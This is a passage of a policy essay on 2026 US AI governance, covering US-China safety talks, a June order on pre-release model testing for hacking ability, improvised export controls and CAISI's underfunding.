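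On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further than the president had, saying he expected the United States and China to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, at a meeting of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). According to the Chinese account of their talks, the two countries would cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Washington had tightened its controls on technology exports to China just days before.

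Trump seems to accept safety measures that barely slow the United States in its race with China and to reject those that might slow it more. A warning channel between the two governments slows neither country, but it may be of little use so far. Neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

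### Recovery or the cost of neglect

The June order came 101 days after the Delhi summit closed. Federal officials gained early access to models, a formal test of the models' hacking ability and closer cooperation with developers. This counts against a strong form of crowding out, in which a focus on growth leaves governments unable or unwilling to act on danger, especially since the president had made opposition to AI rules a central policy.

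But the government's improvised use of export controls may have been a result of earlier neglect. If it had spent 2025 deciding when to restrict a model, how much notice to give and how a company could appeal, it would not have needed to improvise. The Atlantic Council proposes such a system, in which CAISI would assess a model, the Commerce Department could restrict it only on the basis of a written finding, and emergency orders would lapse after 30 days without new evidence. The Council also notes that CAISI is underfunded and has no confirmed director. Some people in the industry now miss Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), so the lack of rules may have hurt growth too.

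The neglect predates the growth agenda. While safety was still the summits' main subject, Congress underfunded the institute in 2024 and passed no law on frontier models. By June 2026, the federal government had been testing Anthropic's models before release for nearly two years, but it had no agreed way to act on the results. Biden's order had not provided one either.

Internal records from 2025 could help distinguish between the two explanations. If officials drafted criteria for restricting dangerous models and their superiors shelved them for the sake of competitiveness, the focus on growth crowded out preparation that would have made June less chaotic. If nobody proposed such criteria because nobody expected a model like Mythos so soon, surprise is the better explanation. It would also help to know whether CAISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards before 9 June, and what it told the Commerce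 Department.

A published framework, a larger budget for CAISI and a law from Congress would suggest that safety work has recovered and can continue after the alarm that revived it fades. Another sudden withdrawal under secret criteria would suggest otherwise. Biological weapons are the hardest test, because the June benchmark covers only hacking and no biological incident has pushed officials to act. If officials extend the benchmark to biology before such an incident occurs, they will have acted on a danger before it caused harm.
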